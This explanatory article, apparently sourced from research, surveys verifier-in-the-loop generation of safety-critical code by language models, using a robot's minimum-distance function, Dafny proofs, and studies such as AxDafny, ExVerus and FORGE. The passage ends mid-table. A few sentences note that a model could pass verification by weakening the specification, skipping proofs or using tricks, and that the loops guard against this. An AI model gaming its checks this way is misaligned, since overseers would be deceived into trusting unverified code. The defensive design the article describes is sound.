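# External verifier loops compared with unguided generation for safety-critical code written by AI models

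## Safety-critical software, code-generating models and program verifiers

A code-generating model is a large language model that writes computer programs from a description in ordinary language. In unguided generation, the model works from the description without feedback from an outside checker. In a verifier loop, each draft goes to an external verifier, a separate tool that uses fixed rules to decide whether a program meets a stated requirement. The verifier returns any failures to the model, which revises the program until it passes or the budget runs out. Program verifiers are much older than language models, and engineers already rely on them where faults are expensive or deadly. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, mention aerospace systems and the embedded software in medical devices, and describe how Airbus adopted CompCert,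 a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

*SWE-205*, NASA's guidance on classifying software, applies the term "safety-critical" to anything that "could cause or lead to severe injury, major damage, or mission failure" if it is badly built or has an uncorrected fault. Software qualifies if it meets any one of five criteria: it contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, runs a safety-critical function, limits the damage after a hazardous event, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. A backup routine that almost never runs can therefore qualify.

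The main standards differ by industry. DO-178C sets objectives for aircraft software according to a level that reflects how severe a failure would be. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of complying with US airworthiness rules. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. Its sixth part deals with software, and ISO (2018) now lists that part for revision. The second edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) sets general requirements across industries, which committees use to develop standards for particular sectors. All three standards require evidence about how a team developed the software as well as about the finished code.

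### One small function, tested and proved

A tool can check a requirement only after someone has written it as a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For example, a process plant may require a valve to open in two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to keep a pressure vessel from rupturing (IEC, 2022). The same overview cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents in which the specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases, the largest group, and design and implementation in 15%. Even a perfect check of the code against its specification would not have prevented the failures in that largest group, because the specification itself was at fault.

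The smaller example used from here on is a mobile robot that carries $n$ distance sensors and must stop when anything comes too close. One function in its controller takes the $n$ readings and returns the smallest. Its specification requires that the result be no larger than any reading and that it be one of the readings. Both requirements are necessary. A function that subtracted one from the smallest reading would meet only the first requirement, and a function that always returned the first reading would guarantee only the second. *Verification with Dafny*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, gives a more extreme example. If the specification for putting two numbers in order requires only that the first output not exceed the second, a function that ignores its inputs and returns 0 and 42 satisfies it.

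Suppose a model writes the robot's function for finding the smallest distance reading unguided and makes one mistake, ending the loop before it reads the last sensor. University of Maryland's *Arrays* tests its own minimum function on the readings 9, 4, 6, 3, 8, for which the correct answer is 3. The faulty function would also return 3, because the smallest reading isn't the last one. It fails only when the nearest obstacle is in front of the last sensor.

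More tests would probably expose this mistake, but they cannot show that the code is correct for every input. Sixteen sensors with 12-bit readings can produce $2^{192}$ different inputs, about $6 \times 10^{57}$, and any test suite covers only a tiny fraction of them. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, distinguishes testing, which samples executions, from formal verification, which establishes that a property holds for every execution that the formal model of the program allows.

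### Kinds of checker

Several kinds of tool can serve as the verifier, and a pass means something different for each. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Checker | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Source code | An executable program, or errors in syntax and types | The program is well formed |
| Tests | The program, sample inputs and expected outputs | A list of failed samples | The program gave the right output on those samples |
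| Pattern-based static analyser | Source code and a catalogue of fault patterns | Warnings with line numbers | Nothing in the code matched the catalogue |
| Bounded model checker | Code, the properties to check and a limit on loop passes | An input that breaks a property, or none | No input breaks a property within the limit |
| Deductive verifier (Dafny, Verus, Frama-C, SPARK) | Code, a specification and hints for the proof | Acceptance, or a list of unproved conditions | The code meets the specification on every input that the specification allows |
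| Proof assistant (Lean, Rocq, Isabelle) | A formal statement and a proof of it | Acceptance, or the goals that remain open | The statement follows from its definitions and the axioms of the logic |

The function that skips the last sensor shows how these tools differ. It compiles and passes the sample test. A pattern-based analyser looks for errors such as uninitialised variables or reads past the end of an array, and a loop that stops one element short causes neither. A bounded model checker, which turns all executions up to the limit into one large logical formula, would find the fault at once and give a concrete input that triggers it, such as the readings 5, 2, for which the function returns 5 instead of 2. If the function were correct and the limit were 16 passes, the checker would cover all possible values of up to 16 readings but usually establish nothing about longer arrays. A deductive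 verifier has no such limit. It would fail to prove that the faulty function's result is less than or equal to every reading, and nobody could complete the proof in a proof assistant, because the statement is false.

The ranking is loose in places. A static analyser examines code that no test runs, while tests can catch a wrong answer that matches no known pattern, so teams normally use both. Some analysers also compute a safe estimate of every value a variable can take, which lets them rule out whole classes of crash. These analysers belong closer to the verifiers in the ranking.

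Deductive verifiers mostly differ in the language they handle. Dafny is its own language, Verus works on Rust, Frama-C on C, and SPARK on a subset of Ada. A deductive verifier hands routine logic to an automatic solver, whereas in a proof assistant the author, human or model, writes out the proof and a small trusted program checks each step. According to Tan, automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. On a benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications that Tan cites, off-the-shelf models produced verified solutions for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, which is a proof assistant.

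### The example in Dafny

Misu and colleagues and the University of Maryland's notes both contain versions of the smallest-element function. With distances in whole millimetres, it can look like this in Dafny:

```dafny
method Nearest(d: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires d.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < d.Length ==> m <= d[i]
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < d.Length && m == d[i]
{
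  m := d[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < d.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= d.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> m <= d[i]
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && m == d[i]
  {
    if d[k] < m { m := d[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must be true before the method runs. Here it rules out an empty array. Dafny assumes the precondition when it verifies the method and must prove it at every call. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true whenever the method returns. They are the two parts of the specification in symbols: `m` is at most `d[i]` at every position `i` in the array, and `m` equals `d[i]` at some position.

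Dafny's guide explains that the verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run, yet must account for every possibility. The programmer therefore supplies loop invariants, facts that stay true on every pass through the loop and that the verifier needs in order to prove the result. In `Nearest`, the invariants state that `k` stays in range, that `m` is no larger than any of the first `k` readings, and that `m` is one of those readings. Dafny proves the invariants by induction. They hold on entry, when `k` is 1 and `m` is the only reading examined, and if they hold before a pass, they hold after it. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the array, so the second and third invariants become the two postconditions. The University of Maryland's notes on arrays recommend writing invariants this way, by taking the postcondition and replacing the array's length with the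 loop counter. To prove that the loop ends, Dafny also finds a quantity that shrinks on each pass, in this case `d.Length - k`.

The verifier uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, an automatic prover for logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects. Misu and colleagues describe how Dafny translates the annotated program into formulas called verification conditions and passes them to an SMT solver named Z3. The solver searches for values that make a formula true. To prove a conclusion, the verifier submits the assumptions together with the opposite of that conclusion. If no values satisfy the combination, the conclusion always follows from the assumptions.

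Take the pass on which the new reading is smaller than `m`, so that `m` becomes `d[k]`. One condition to prove is

$$\big(\forall i<k:\ m \le d[i]\big)\ \wedge\ d[k] < m\ \ \Rightarrow\ \ \forall i \le k:\ d[k] \le d[i].$$

A counterexample would need a position $i \le k$ with $d[i] < d[k]$. The position cannot be $k$ itself, since no number is smaller than itself. For any earlier position, the assumptions give $m \le d[i] < d[k] < m$, which is impossible. The solver finds no counterexample, so the condition holds for arrays of any length. Such small steps are quick to check. In Toccata's *Minimum and maximum of an array of integers*, which covers a similar function in another verifier, Why3, a solver took about 0.01 seconds to show that an array access stays in bounds and 0.12 seconds to prove the starting case of one invariant.

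A model that writes verified Dafny must therefore write the executable code as well as the invariants and other proof hints. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) calls these tasks program synthesis and proof synthesis. The finished proof covers only what is in the specification. On the easier set of contest problems in the paper, the system produced 75 verified programs, but 39 exceeded the contest's time limit and 4 exceeded its memory limit, because the specifications didn't bound either. A robot's braking code must also meet deadlines, and the specification of `Nearest` above doesn't include any.

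### Correct programs that fail the check

A verifier's rejection is weaker evidence that code is wrong than a pass is that it is correct. The University of Maryland's notes build a function that finds an array's smallest element in stages, starting with only the first half of the specification. Dafny rejects the bare code because `a[0]` might lie outside the array. Once the precondition is added, Dafny accepts the array accesses but still cannot prove the postcondition. Adding an invariant about the elements examined so far and a bound on the counter completes the proof. The executable lines are the same in the rejected and accepted versions.

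A post on Dafny's blog describes a correct integer square-root program that fails verification until someone adds the single invariant `r*r <= N`. The post lists three possible reasons for any failed proof: a wrong specification, wrong code, or missing hints. In a test it reports, removing the hints from 326 Dafny programs caused 83 of them, about a quarter, to fail, while Z3 could still prove the rest. The programs came from *DafnyBench* (2024), which includes a binary search that passes with two invariants and fails without them.

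Dafny's error messages do little to show whether the code is wrong or the proof is incomplete. In a transcript in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), Dafny returns a line number and the message "a postcondition could not be proved on this return path". Faulty code and a missing invariant can both produce that message. Verification can fail even with the right invariants, because Dafny's solver, Z3, can miss a proof that exists. The code then needs intermediate assertions to guide Z3 to the proof.

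Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. Designers of deductive verifiers therefore choose to let their tools return "not proved" for some correct programs, but the tools should never return "proved" for a program that violates its specification.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually score unguided generation with pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of $k$ independent drafts passes the check. Breen and colleagues use pass@1, a single attempt with no iteration, as their baseline. If each draft for a task succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ drafts is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice an experimenter draws $N$ drafts, counts the $c$ that pass, and computes the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them contains a success:

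$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

averaged over all tasks.

Pass@1 is an average over tasks of differing difficulty, so it does not determine how much further drafts would add. If every task has a 30% chance of being solved per draft, five drafts solve 83% of them. If half the tasks have a 60% chance and the other half have none, pass@1 is again 30%, but five drafts solve only about 49%.

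The matching score for a verifier loop is repair@k, the share of tasks solved within $k$ repair rounds. In each round, the model revises a failed draft after seeing the feedback. A loop with three repair rounds writes up to four drafts, including the initial one, so the fair comparison for repair@3 is pass@4.

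## How a verifier loop turns a failed proof into the next draft

A verifier loop starts with a description of the task, a specification, a verifier and a budget of $B$ repair rounds. It then runs like this:

```text
draft  := model(task, specification)
rounds := 0
repeat:
    result := verifier(draft, specification)
    if result is a pass:  return draft
    if rounds = B:        return "no verified program"
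    feedback := translate(result, draft)
    draft  := model(task, specification, draft, feedback)
    rounds := rounds + 1
```

The `translate` step is often ordinary code that trims the verifier's output and puts it in a prompt with the failed draft. Working systems also check that each new draft leaves the specification unchanged, because a model could otherwise pass verification by weakening it.

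*VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for Verus, a verifier for Rust, and covers two cases the sketch above leaves out. A repair step can produce several candidate revisions. If none of them meets the system's acceptance rules, the next round starts from the old program, and the failed round still counts. The run also ends early if Verus's output contains no error of a type the system recognises.

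### Filter, feedback and reward

A verifier can also work as a filter, without a loop. The model generates a batch of drafts, and the verifier rejects the bad ones without returning the reasons to the model. This is enough if one draft happens to be right, but the fiftieth draft is based on no more information than the first. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise two earlier systems on these grounds in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*. In their own system, FORGE, every verification failure becomes a correction prompt for the next draft.

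The verifier's verdict can also be used as a training reward. Tan used it to raise a model's pass rate on Dafny tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) rewards a model when Verus accepts its repaired proof, but gives no reward if the repair changes the executable code.

Feedback within a loop needs no training, and the gains can look large. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models wrote correct proofs in 56.4% of 1,000 evaluations without feedback and in 79.7% with it. The first figure is for a single response and the second is for the final proof after revision, so some of the difference may come from having more attempts. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) separates that effect from repair itself.

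### Three rounds on the robot's function

The robot's smallest-reading function shows what happens inside the loop. The specification is the one from `Nearest`. Suppose the loop runs Dafny together with a small search tool, which executes each draft on short arrays and looks for an input that breaks the specification. The body of the model's first draft is:

```dafny
  m := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < d.Length
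    invariant 0 <= k <= d.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> m <= d[i]
  {
    if d[k] < m { m := d[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
```

Starting the minimum at 0, as one would a sum, is wrong because distances are never negative, so no reading ever replaces the 0. Dafny proves the first postcondition but cannot prove the second, that the result is one of the readings. The search tool finds a counterexample, the array [3], for which the function returns 0. A robot running this code would always detect an obstacle at zero distance and would never move. The next prompt contains the draft, the failed postcondition and the counterexample.

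In the second draft, the model changes the first two lines to `m := d[0]` and `var k := 1`. The code is now correct for every array the precondition allows. Dafny still rejects it, with the same message about the same postcondition, because after a loop Dafny keeps only the invariants and the exit condition as facts about the variables the loop changed. For the readings [5, 2], the two invariants permit a final state with `k = 2` and `m = 1`, since 1 is smaller than both readings, even though no run of the program reaches that state.

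The search tool finds no failing input this time. That proves nothing about longer arrays, but it suggests that the code is fine and the proof is incomplete. The third draft keeps the executable lines and adds one invariant:

```dafny
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && m == d[i]
```

Dafny accepts it.

The same error message required a change to the code in the first round and a change to the proof in the second, and the model used the counterexample to tell which was needed. If it had misread the first message, it would have looked for an invariant that cannot exist. If it had misread the second, it might have rewritten a correct function and introduced a new fault.

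Larger proofs fail in more ways. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, list four causes: a false statement, an invariant that is too weak, a missing fact, and too much material for the solver to search. To tell these apart, they run a Python copy of the algorithm on random inputs. One test looks for invariants that are false in a state the program actually reaches. Another alters a real state so that the assumptions still hold, runs the next piece of code, and checks whether the required conclusion still follows. This second test is meant to catch states like `m = 1` above, which the invariants allow but which never occur. Wesselink and colleagues also examined seven proof failures that had persisted through every technique for easing the solver's work, and found that the statement was false in all seven.

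### What the tools return

Verus's error messages are about as brief as Dafny's. A typical one, "invariant not satisfied at end of loop body", doesn't show whether the invariant is wrong or too weak. Verus also counts the verified obligations and the errors.

The solver behind the verifier could in principle supply a counterexample, but its output is often unusable. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show this in *ExVerus* with a function that finds the largest element of an array, nearly the mirror image of the robot's function. Verus turned the program into a 7,083-line query. The solver returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log describing an array of 1,681 elements, most of whose values were unspecified. ExVerus instead has the model write a short solver query about the original program, with the array fixed at two elements. This query produces a readable state in which both elements are −1,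 the counter is 1 and the supposed maximum is 0.

For invariant errors, ExVerus then puts those values into a copy of the loop body and uses Verus to check whether the invariant fails there. A model then judges whether the program could reach that state. If it could, the invariant is wrong and needs replacing; otherwise it needs strengthening, as in the robot's second draft.

Yang and colleagues compared ExVerus with a plain loop that returns Verus's error message to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the plain loop solved 83.6% of a general set of proof tasks and ExVerus solved 88.4%. On a harder set of 68 tasks, the rates were 29.4% and 41.2%. A stripped-down ExVerus showed the model counterexamples but did not validate them or choose a repair strategy by type of failure. It scored about the same as the plain loop, at 84.9% and 29.4%, so readable counterexamples did little on their own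 for this model. The full system also generates five candidate repairs at a time and keeps the one that rules out the most counterexamples, so the extra drafts may explain part of its lead.

A bounded model checker returns a sequence of program states that ends in the violation, with the value of each variable in each state. The AI model can follow the sequence and change the step that goes wrong. Because the sequence comes from a possible execution of the program, as the checker represents it, the AI model rarely needs to check whether the fault is real.

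Controllers that run in parallel can fail without producing a wrong value. FDR4, one of the three verifiers in FORGE, checks a model of the whole system for deadlock and returns the trace of events leading to the point where nothing more can happen. For the robot, such a trace might end with the sensor process waiting to send a stop signal while the motor process waits for a speed command. The AI model could then add a transition that lets the motor process accept the stop signal in that state.

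A proof assistant returns the goals that remain open and the facts available for proving them. In Isabelle, which FORGE also uses, an open goal about deadlock might be a list of states for which the automatic proof method found no possible next step. The model can prove a lemma that covers those states, or it can find that the controller does get stuck in one of them and repair the code. An open goal is more detailed than a Dafny error message, but it also leaves unclear whether the code is wrong or the proof is incomplete.

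In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, models had the highest repair rate on proofs that had the right form and reached the required conclusion but contained a rejected step, repairing 125 of 159 (78.6%). Rejected steps were still the most common failure at the end, in 127 of the 203 tasks that never produced an accepted proof.

### Two early loops

In *A New Era in Software Security*, Charalambous, Tihanyi and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-3.5 to ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 short programs and checked each with a limit of 50 loop iterations and 10 seconds. ESBMC passed 350 programs, found buffer overflows on user input in 413 and other faults in 123, and reached no verdict on 114.

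One repair loop gave the model the faulty program and a counterexample from the verifier ESBMC, then checked the model's answer, for up to ten attempts. After each failed attempt, it added ESBMC's new output to the conversation. In one example, a program reads a word of any length into an array with room for ten characters. ESBMC reported the line and the violated property, a buffer overflow on `scanf`, C's standard input function. The model's repair limited the input to nine characters, which leaves room for the marker that ends a string in C.

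The method repaired 16 of 20 randomly chosen programs with input overflows and 14 of 20 with faulty pointer or array accesses. The pointer and array repairs took at most three rounds, and Charalambous and colleagues warn that new errors become likely after four or five. ESBMC checked for general faults such as overflows, so nobody had to write a specification for each program. A repaired program could therefore pass the check and still compute the wrong result.

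GPT-3.5 accepted only a limited amount of text, so later work on the same approach had to limit how much code the model was shown. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) describes showing a window of code around the reported line, with about 90% of it before the line and 10% after. It also describes showing only the faulty line, since many memory errors need no other change. A single line would probably not be enough for faults that involve several threads. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the model checker's development, gives repair rates of up to 80% for buffer and pointer faults but only about 41% for deadlocks and data races.

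*VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024), from the truck maker Scania and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, checks programs against full specifications rather than for general faults. The tool takes a formal specification, an English description and a set of tests, and has the model write ten C programs. It compiles each one and checks it with Frama-C. If all ten fail, the tool selects the program that passes the most tests, breaking ties at random, and puts it into a new prompt with the compiler's or verifier's feedback. The model then writes ten revisions, and the process can repeat up to ten times.

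With GPT-3.5, the tool solved 9 of 15 contest problems in the initial batch and 13 after the repair rounds. Three of the four extra solutions came in the first round and one in the third. On one of the two unsolved problems, the model kept writing loops despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Newer models did somewhat better, with GPT-4o solving 14 problems and Llama 3.1 70B solving all 15.

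Two variations of the experiment make it unclear how much the details in the verifier's feedback helped. In one, the model saw only the English description, and after a failure it learned only that the code had not verified. That version also solved 13 problems, up from 10 in its initial batch, though it took longer overall. In the other, the model wrote 100 programs per problem with no feedback and solved 12. The experiment used only 15 problems, too few to distinguish these results with confidence.

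VeCoGen's test problems also rarely produced the harder kind of failure, where the code is correct but the proof is incomplete. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues excluded every problem whose reference solution contained a loop, partly because loops need invariants and partly because coding rules for cars restrict loops. A correct program without loops usually verifies with no extra hints, so when the verifier rejected a program, the code was nearly always wrong. The experiment would have excluded the robot's second draft, which was correct but lacked a complete proof.

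### Loops with newer models

In AxDafny, a system Breen and colleagues built in 2026, one model writes a complete Dafny file. Simple text checks then reject any file that drops part of the specification or uses a command to skip a proof. Dafny checks the files that pass, and a second model reviews the result for tricks the text checks missed. If any stage fails, the first model tries again, up to 20 attempts in all.

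The loop sketched at the start of this section keeps only the last draft. AxDafny gives the model the last attempt in full, including its reasoning and the feedback, plus a notebook of lessons from all earlier attempts. A model rewrites the notebook after each round. The notebook should help keep the writer from retrying an idea in round twelve that failed in round three, without filling the prompt with every earlier draft.

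AxDafny produced verified solutions to 56.4% of 250 contest problems that required the model to write both the program and the proof, compared with 11.6% for a single draft from GPT-5.5.

| Difficulty | One GPT-5.5 draft | AxDafny, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (100 problems) | 13% | 75% |
| Medium (100 problems) | 14% | 52% |
| Hard (50 problems) | 4% | 28% |

The comparison sets one draft against as many as 20, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

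Breen and colleagues also ran AxDafny on *DafnyBench*, where the code is already correct and only the proof hints are missing. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny verified 92.7% of the 782 programs, compared with 68.5% for a single draft from the same model. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. On the contest problems, the success rate kept rising for more rounds, perhaps because the model had to correct the program as well as the proof.

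Verifiers often report several errors at once, so a loop needs an order for repairing them. Jiang and colleagues studied this order in two existing systems for Verus, both of which use fixed priorities. In one of their examples, a function adds the numbers from 1 to $n$, and Verus reports that an invariant may fail and that the sum may overflow. Under the fixed order, the loop starts with the overflow and then fails to get past a single assertion before its five rounds run out. If the loop repairs the invariant first, the program verifies in the fifth round, because the invariant relates the running sum to a quantity with a known upper limit, which also rules out the overflow.

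Sun and colleagues found a related problem with counterexamples. In their binary search example, one invariant includes an index it should leave out. When the invariants that keep the indices in range were missing, the diagnosis referred to an array position that the faulty invariant didn't cover. Once those invariants were added, the counterexample led directly to the repair, which was to change `high <= i` to `high < i`. The researchers trained a model to establish such basic facts first and to write its own counterexamples. On 471 problems, it repaired 61.6% of proofs at the first attempt and 72.2% within three, about six percentage points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both measures.

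VeruSteer learns the order of repairs from recorded runs. Jiang and colleagues had the two systems try repairing every reported error type at each step, for up to five rounds, which produced 3,224 branching records of possible repairs. They trained a small network to choose which error to repair next, based on the program, the verifier's output and the choices made so far. On 1,270 test records, VeruSteer raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194, gaining 12 and losing 3.

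Choosing a better order would have helped little. Among the 1,085 cases where the fixed order failed, Jiang and colleagues recorded another order that succeeded in only 15, so perfect choices would have raised the total to 200. They recorded only one repair attempt per branch, and a different attempt might have worked. Still, the main obstacle was the repair itself, at least for the model they used, DeepSeek-Chat, with a budget of five rounds.

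Wesselink and colleagues put the loop inside a ten-step workflow that starts from an algorithm in a scientific paper. The workflow uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

| Steps | Work | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Claude writes pseudocode and a contract of pre- and postconditions | A person reviews both and locks the contract |
| 3–4 | Tools generate Python and Dafny versions | Random tests of the Python version |
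| 5–6 | Claude writes invariants and plans the lemmas | Random tests of each invariant |
| 7 | Claude drafts the full proof without running Dafny | None yet |
| 8 | Subagents repair one proof obligation at a time | Dafny, on each obligation alone |
| 9 | Subagents reorganise the proof | Dafny, on the complete file |
| 10 | Claude stores the session records for later use | None |

Only steps 8 and 9 form a verifier loop in the sense used here, and they can lead back to revising the invariants in steps 5 and 6. The earlier steps are meant to remove false statements before Dafny checks them. The lock covers the contract and every definition it depends on, because changing a definition could weaken the contract without altering its text.

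The workflow needs separate steps for single obligations and for the complete file, because obligations that pass individually can fail when checked together. Dafny normally sends several obligations to the solver at once, and the extra facts can make it time out. This caused 36 timeouts in the main routine of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the points in a network that every route to a given destination must cross. Hiding most definitions from the solver and proving the necessary facts in separate lemmas removed all the timeouts and cut the solver's work from about 2.1 billion units to 144 million. An ordinary error message would have given the model little reason to try this, so the workflow also measures the solver's work on each obligation and returns that to the model.

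The workflow produced verified versions of 37 algorithms, mostly from graph theory. Nineteen took about a day from the first pseudocode to a passing proof, while the slowest took 123 days, including long periods when work stalled. One other algorithm remained unfinished. People contributed proof ideas in the early months but later mostly supervised. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up points in a network, a person only chose the problem and watched progress, although Claude could draw on a detailed proof other researchers had already written in Isabelle.

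These algorithms are all well known and probably appear in Claude's training data. Wesselink and colleagues did not test the steps separately or compare the workflow with people working without it, so the verifier loop's contribution is unknown.

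## A comparison with and without verifier feedback on three robot controllers

Wei and colleagues tried to measure how much verifier feedback contributes with FORGE. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write Java controllers for three robots in three ways: in a single draft, in a loop with feedback from three verifiers, and in a loop with feedback only from the compiler and other early checks. The final code from every run with verifier feedback passed all three verifiers. None of the single drafts did, nor did the final code from any run with only the early checks. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to luck. However, the three methods seem to have differed in more than their feedback, and a controller could pass every check and still break its requirements.

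### From Java to three formal models

Dafny, FDR4 and Isabelle cannot check Java directly, so FORGE translates the code first. Wei and colleagues asked Claude for Java instead of a model in RoboChart, a state-machine language for robots that already has tools for formal checking. They chose Java mainly because language models write it better, as there are hundreds of millions of public Java files and only a few hundred public RoboChart models. Engineers can also read the Java and combine it with existing code.

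Claude writes the program in five steps. It plans the classes, writes a skeleton that compiles, fills in the sensor and actuator code, writes the controller, and reviews the program for invented defaults and ambiguities. Alongside the Java, Claude records which requirement each part of the program implements. Three quick checks follow. One compiles the code. A coverage check compares Claude's record with the requirements. A linter enforces FORGE's coding rules by looking for forbidden code patterns.

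The rules exist because the translator finds the state machine by matching patterns in the code. Each controller must have a single `step` method built from nested if-else statements. The outer level selects the current mode, and the inner level lists the possible transitions in order of priority. The rules forbid several modern Java features, such as lambdas and streams, because the translator cannot convert them. Wei and colleagues compare these rules to MISRA C, guidelines that restrict how engineers use C in critical systems.

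FORGE then generates three files for the verifiers. The Dafny file comes directly from the Java and contains preconditions and postconditions for each transition. The other two come from a RoboChart state machine that FORGE extracts from the Java. One is for FDR4, which the University of Oxford's *FDR Documentation* describes as a refinement checker for CSP, a notation that models a system as processes exchanging events. FORGE uses FDR4 to check that the controller can neither deadlock nor diverge (run through internal steps forever without responding to any event). The other is for Isabelle, which must prove that every transition preserves the model's invariants and that some transition is always available.

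A final audit tests for vacuous proofs, which succeed because the statement proved doesn't constrain the program's behaviour. Wei and colleagues added it after their early templates generated conditions that were `true`. They strengthened the templates and used the same ones in all three arms. They call a run converged when the program passes every check.

FORGE's correction prompts identify the faulty lines of Java and include the tool's output and a suggested fix. Claude edits the existing Java instead of starting again.

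### The three robots

| | Ground robot | Underwater safety governor | Chemical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Controllers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Operating modes | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Methods verified in Dafny | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Lemmas proved in Isabelle | 10 | 20 | 9 |

Wei and colleagues took all three cases from other researchers' work, partly to avoid choosing problems that suited FORGE. The ground robot comes from the University of York's *SRanger*, a published model of the robot's software and body. The *SRanger* page lists no requirements, so the 23 used in the experiment appear to be Wei and colleagues' own.

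The safety governor has the most detailed published requirements. *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the Last Response Engine, which sits between an underwater vehicle's operator and its autopilot. It has four modes: operator control, normal automatic operation, high caution near obstacles, and collision avoidance. The governor may switch from operator control to normal operation, for example, only if the operator requests it and the vehicle is moving at less than 0.1 metres per second, more than 300 millimetres from any fixed obstacle, more than 7.5 metres from any moving one, and outside all exclusion zones. The governor must also never deadlock.

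The chemical detector wanders at random, avoids obstacles and samples the air. If it finds a dangerous concentration of gas, it drops a flag, reports the location and stops. One of its controllers analyses the gas readings and the other moves the robot.

### What each verifier catches

Wei and colleagues assign each kind of defect to one of the tools:

| Defect | Caught by | Suggested correction |
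|---|---|---|
| A transition breaks its precondition or postcondition | Dafny | Make the transition depend on a distinguishing event |
| A mode responds to no event, so the controller gets stuck | FDR4 | Add a transition that an event can trigger |
| The controller cycles through internal steps forever | FDR4 | Add an event to break the cycle |
| No transition covers one of the states | Isabelle | Add an idle transition |
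| A transition breaks an invariant | Isabelle | Change how the transition updates the state |
| The condition to prove is trivial | The audit | Generate a meaningful condition |

Dafny failed more often than the other two verifiers, usually for a reason that a simplified version of the underwater governor can show:

```java
if (mode == Mode.NORMAL) {
    if (operatorRequest)   { mode = Mode.OPERATOR; }
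    else if (obstacleNear) { mode = Mode.CAUTION; }
}
```

For the transition to high caution, FORGE would generate a postcondition that the mode is `CAUTION` afterwards if `obstacleNear` is true. If an obstacle is near and the operator has also asked for control, the earlier branch runs and sets the mode to `OPERATOR`, which makes the postcondition false. Dafny correctly rejects the code, but the Java may be doing what the designer intended, since an operator's request could reasonably come first. The suggested correction would tie the caution transition to its own event, such as a new sensor reading, so that the two conditions no longer conflict. A Dafny failure in FORGE can therefore mean that the generated postcondition does not account for the priority of the branches, and Claude then changes the code to satisfy that postcondition.

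Isabelle's main contribution was finding a deadlock that the other two verifiers missed. Claude had left the code block for the `Final` mode of the detector's gas-analysis controller empty. Dafny accepted this because there was no transition to check. FDR4 accepted it too, probably because CSP distinguishes a process that has finished from one that is stuck.

Yan, Foster and Habli (2023) explain the proof that failed in *Automated Compositional Verification for Robotic State Machines using Isabelle/HOL*. Each transition becomes an operation with a precondition. To show that a machine with $n$ operations never deadlocks, one needs an invariant $I$, true in every state the machine can reach, such that

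$$I \Rightarrow \text{pre}_1 \vee \text{pre}_2 \vee \dots \vee \text{pre}_n.$$

Every such state must satisfy the precondition of at least one operation. If an operation takes an input, the set of possible inputs must also be non-empty. No operation's precondition was true in `Final`, so Isabelle returned that state as an open goal. Following FORGE's correction, Claude added a transition that stays in `Final` whenever the clock ticks, and the proof then succeeded.

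This deadlock posed no danger to the robot. The University of York's *Autonomous Chemical Detector* requires the gas-analysis controller to deadlock only after a stop event, so stopping there is intended. Yan and colleagues verified the same controller and exempted its final state by adding a do-nothing operation named `Bypass` to the model. FORGE adds similar behaviour to the Java itself. Wei and colleagues agree that the empty mode is harmless in Java and use the example to show that the verifiers check different properties. The example does show this, but it is weak evidence that Isabelle catches dangerous faults that the others miss.

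FDR4 found a more serious problem in York's own work on the detector, years before FORGE. In an early version of the model, the robot's movement controller would accept only a turn command while avoiding an obstacle. If the gas-analysis controller sent a stop command then, the movement controller could not respond, and the system deadlocked. Each controller could look sensible alone because the fault lay in how they worked together. Adding the missing transitions, and specifying that one movement operation always finishes, removed the deadlock.

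### Results from the three arms

The table shows how many runs ended with a program that all three verifiers accepted.

| | Single draft | Loop with verifier feedback | Loop with early checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Underwater governor | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
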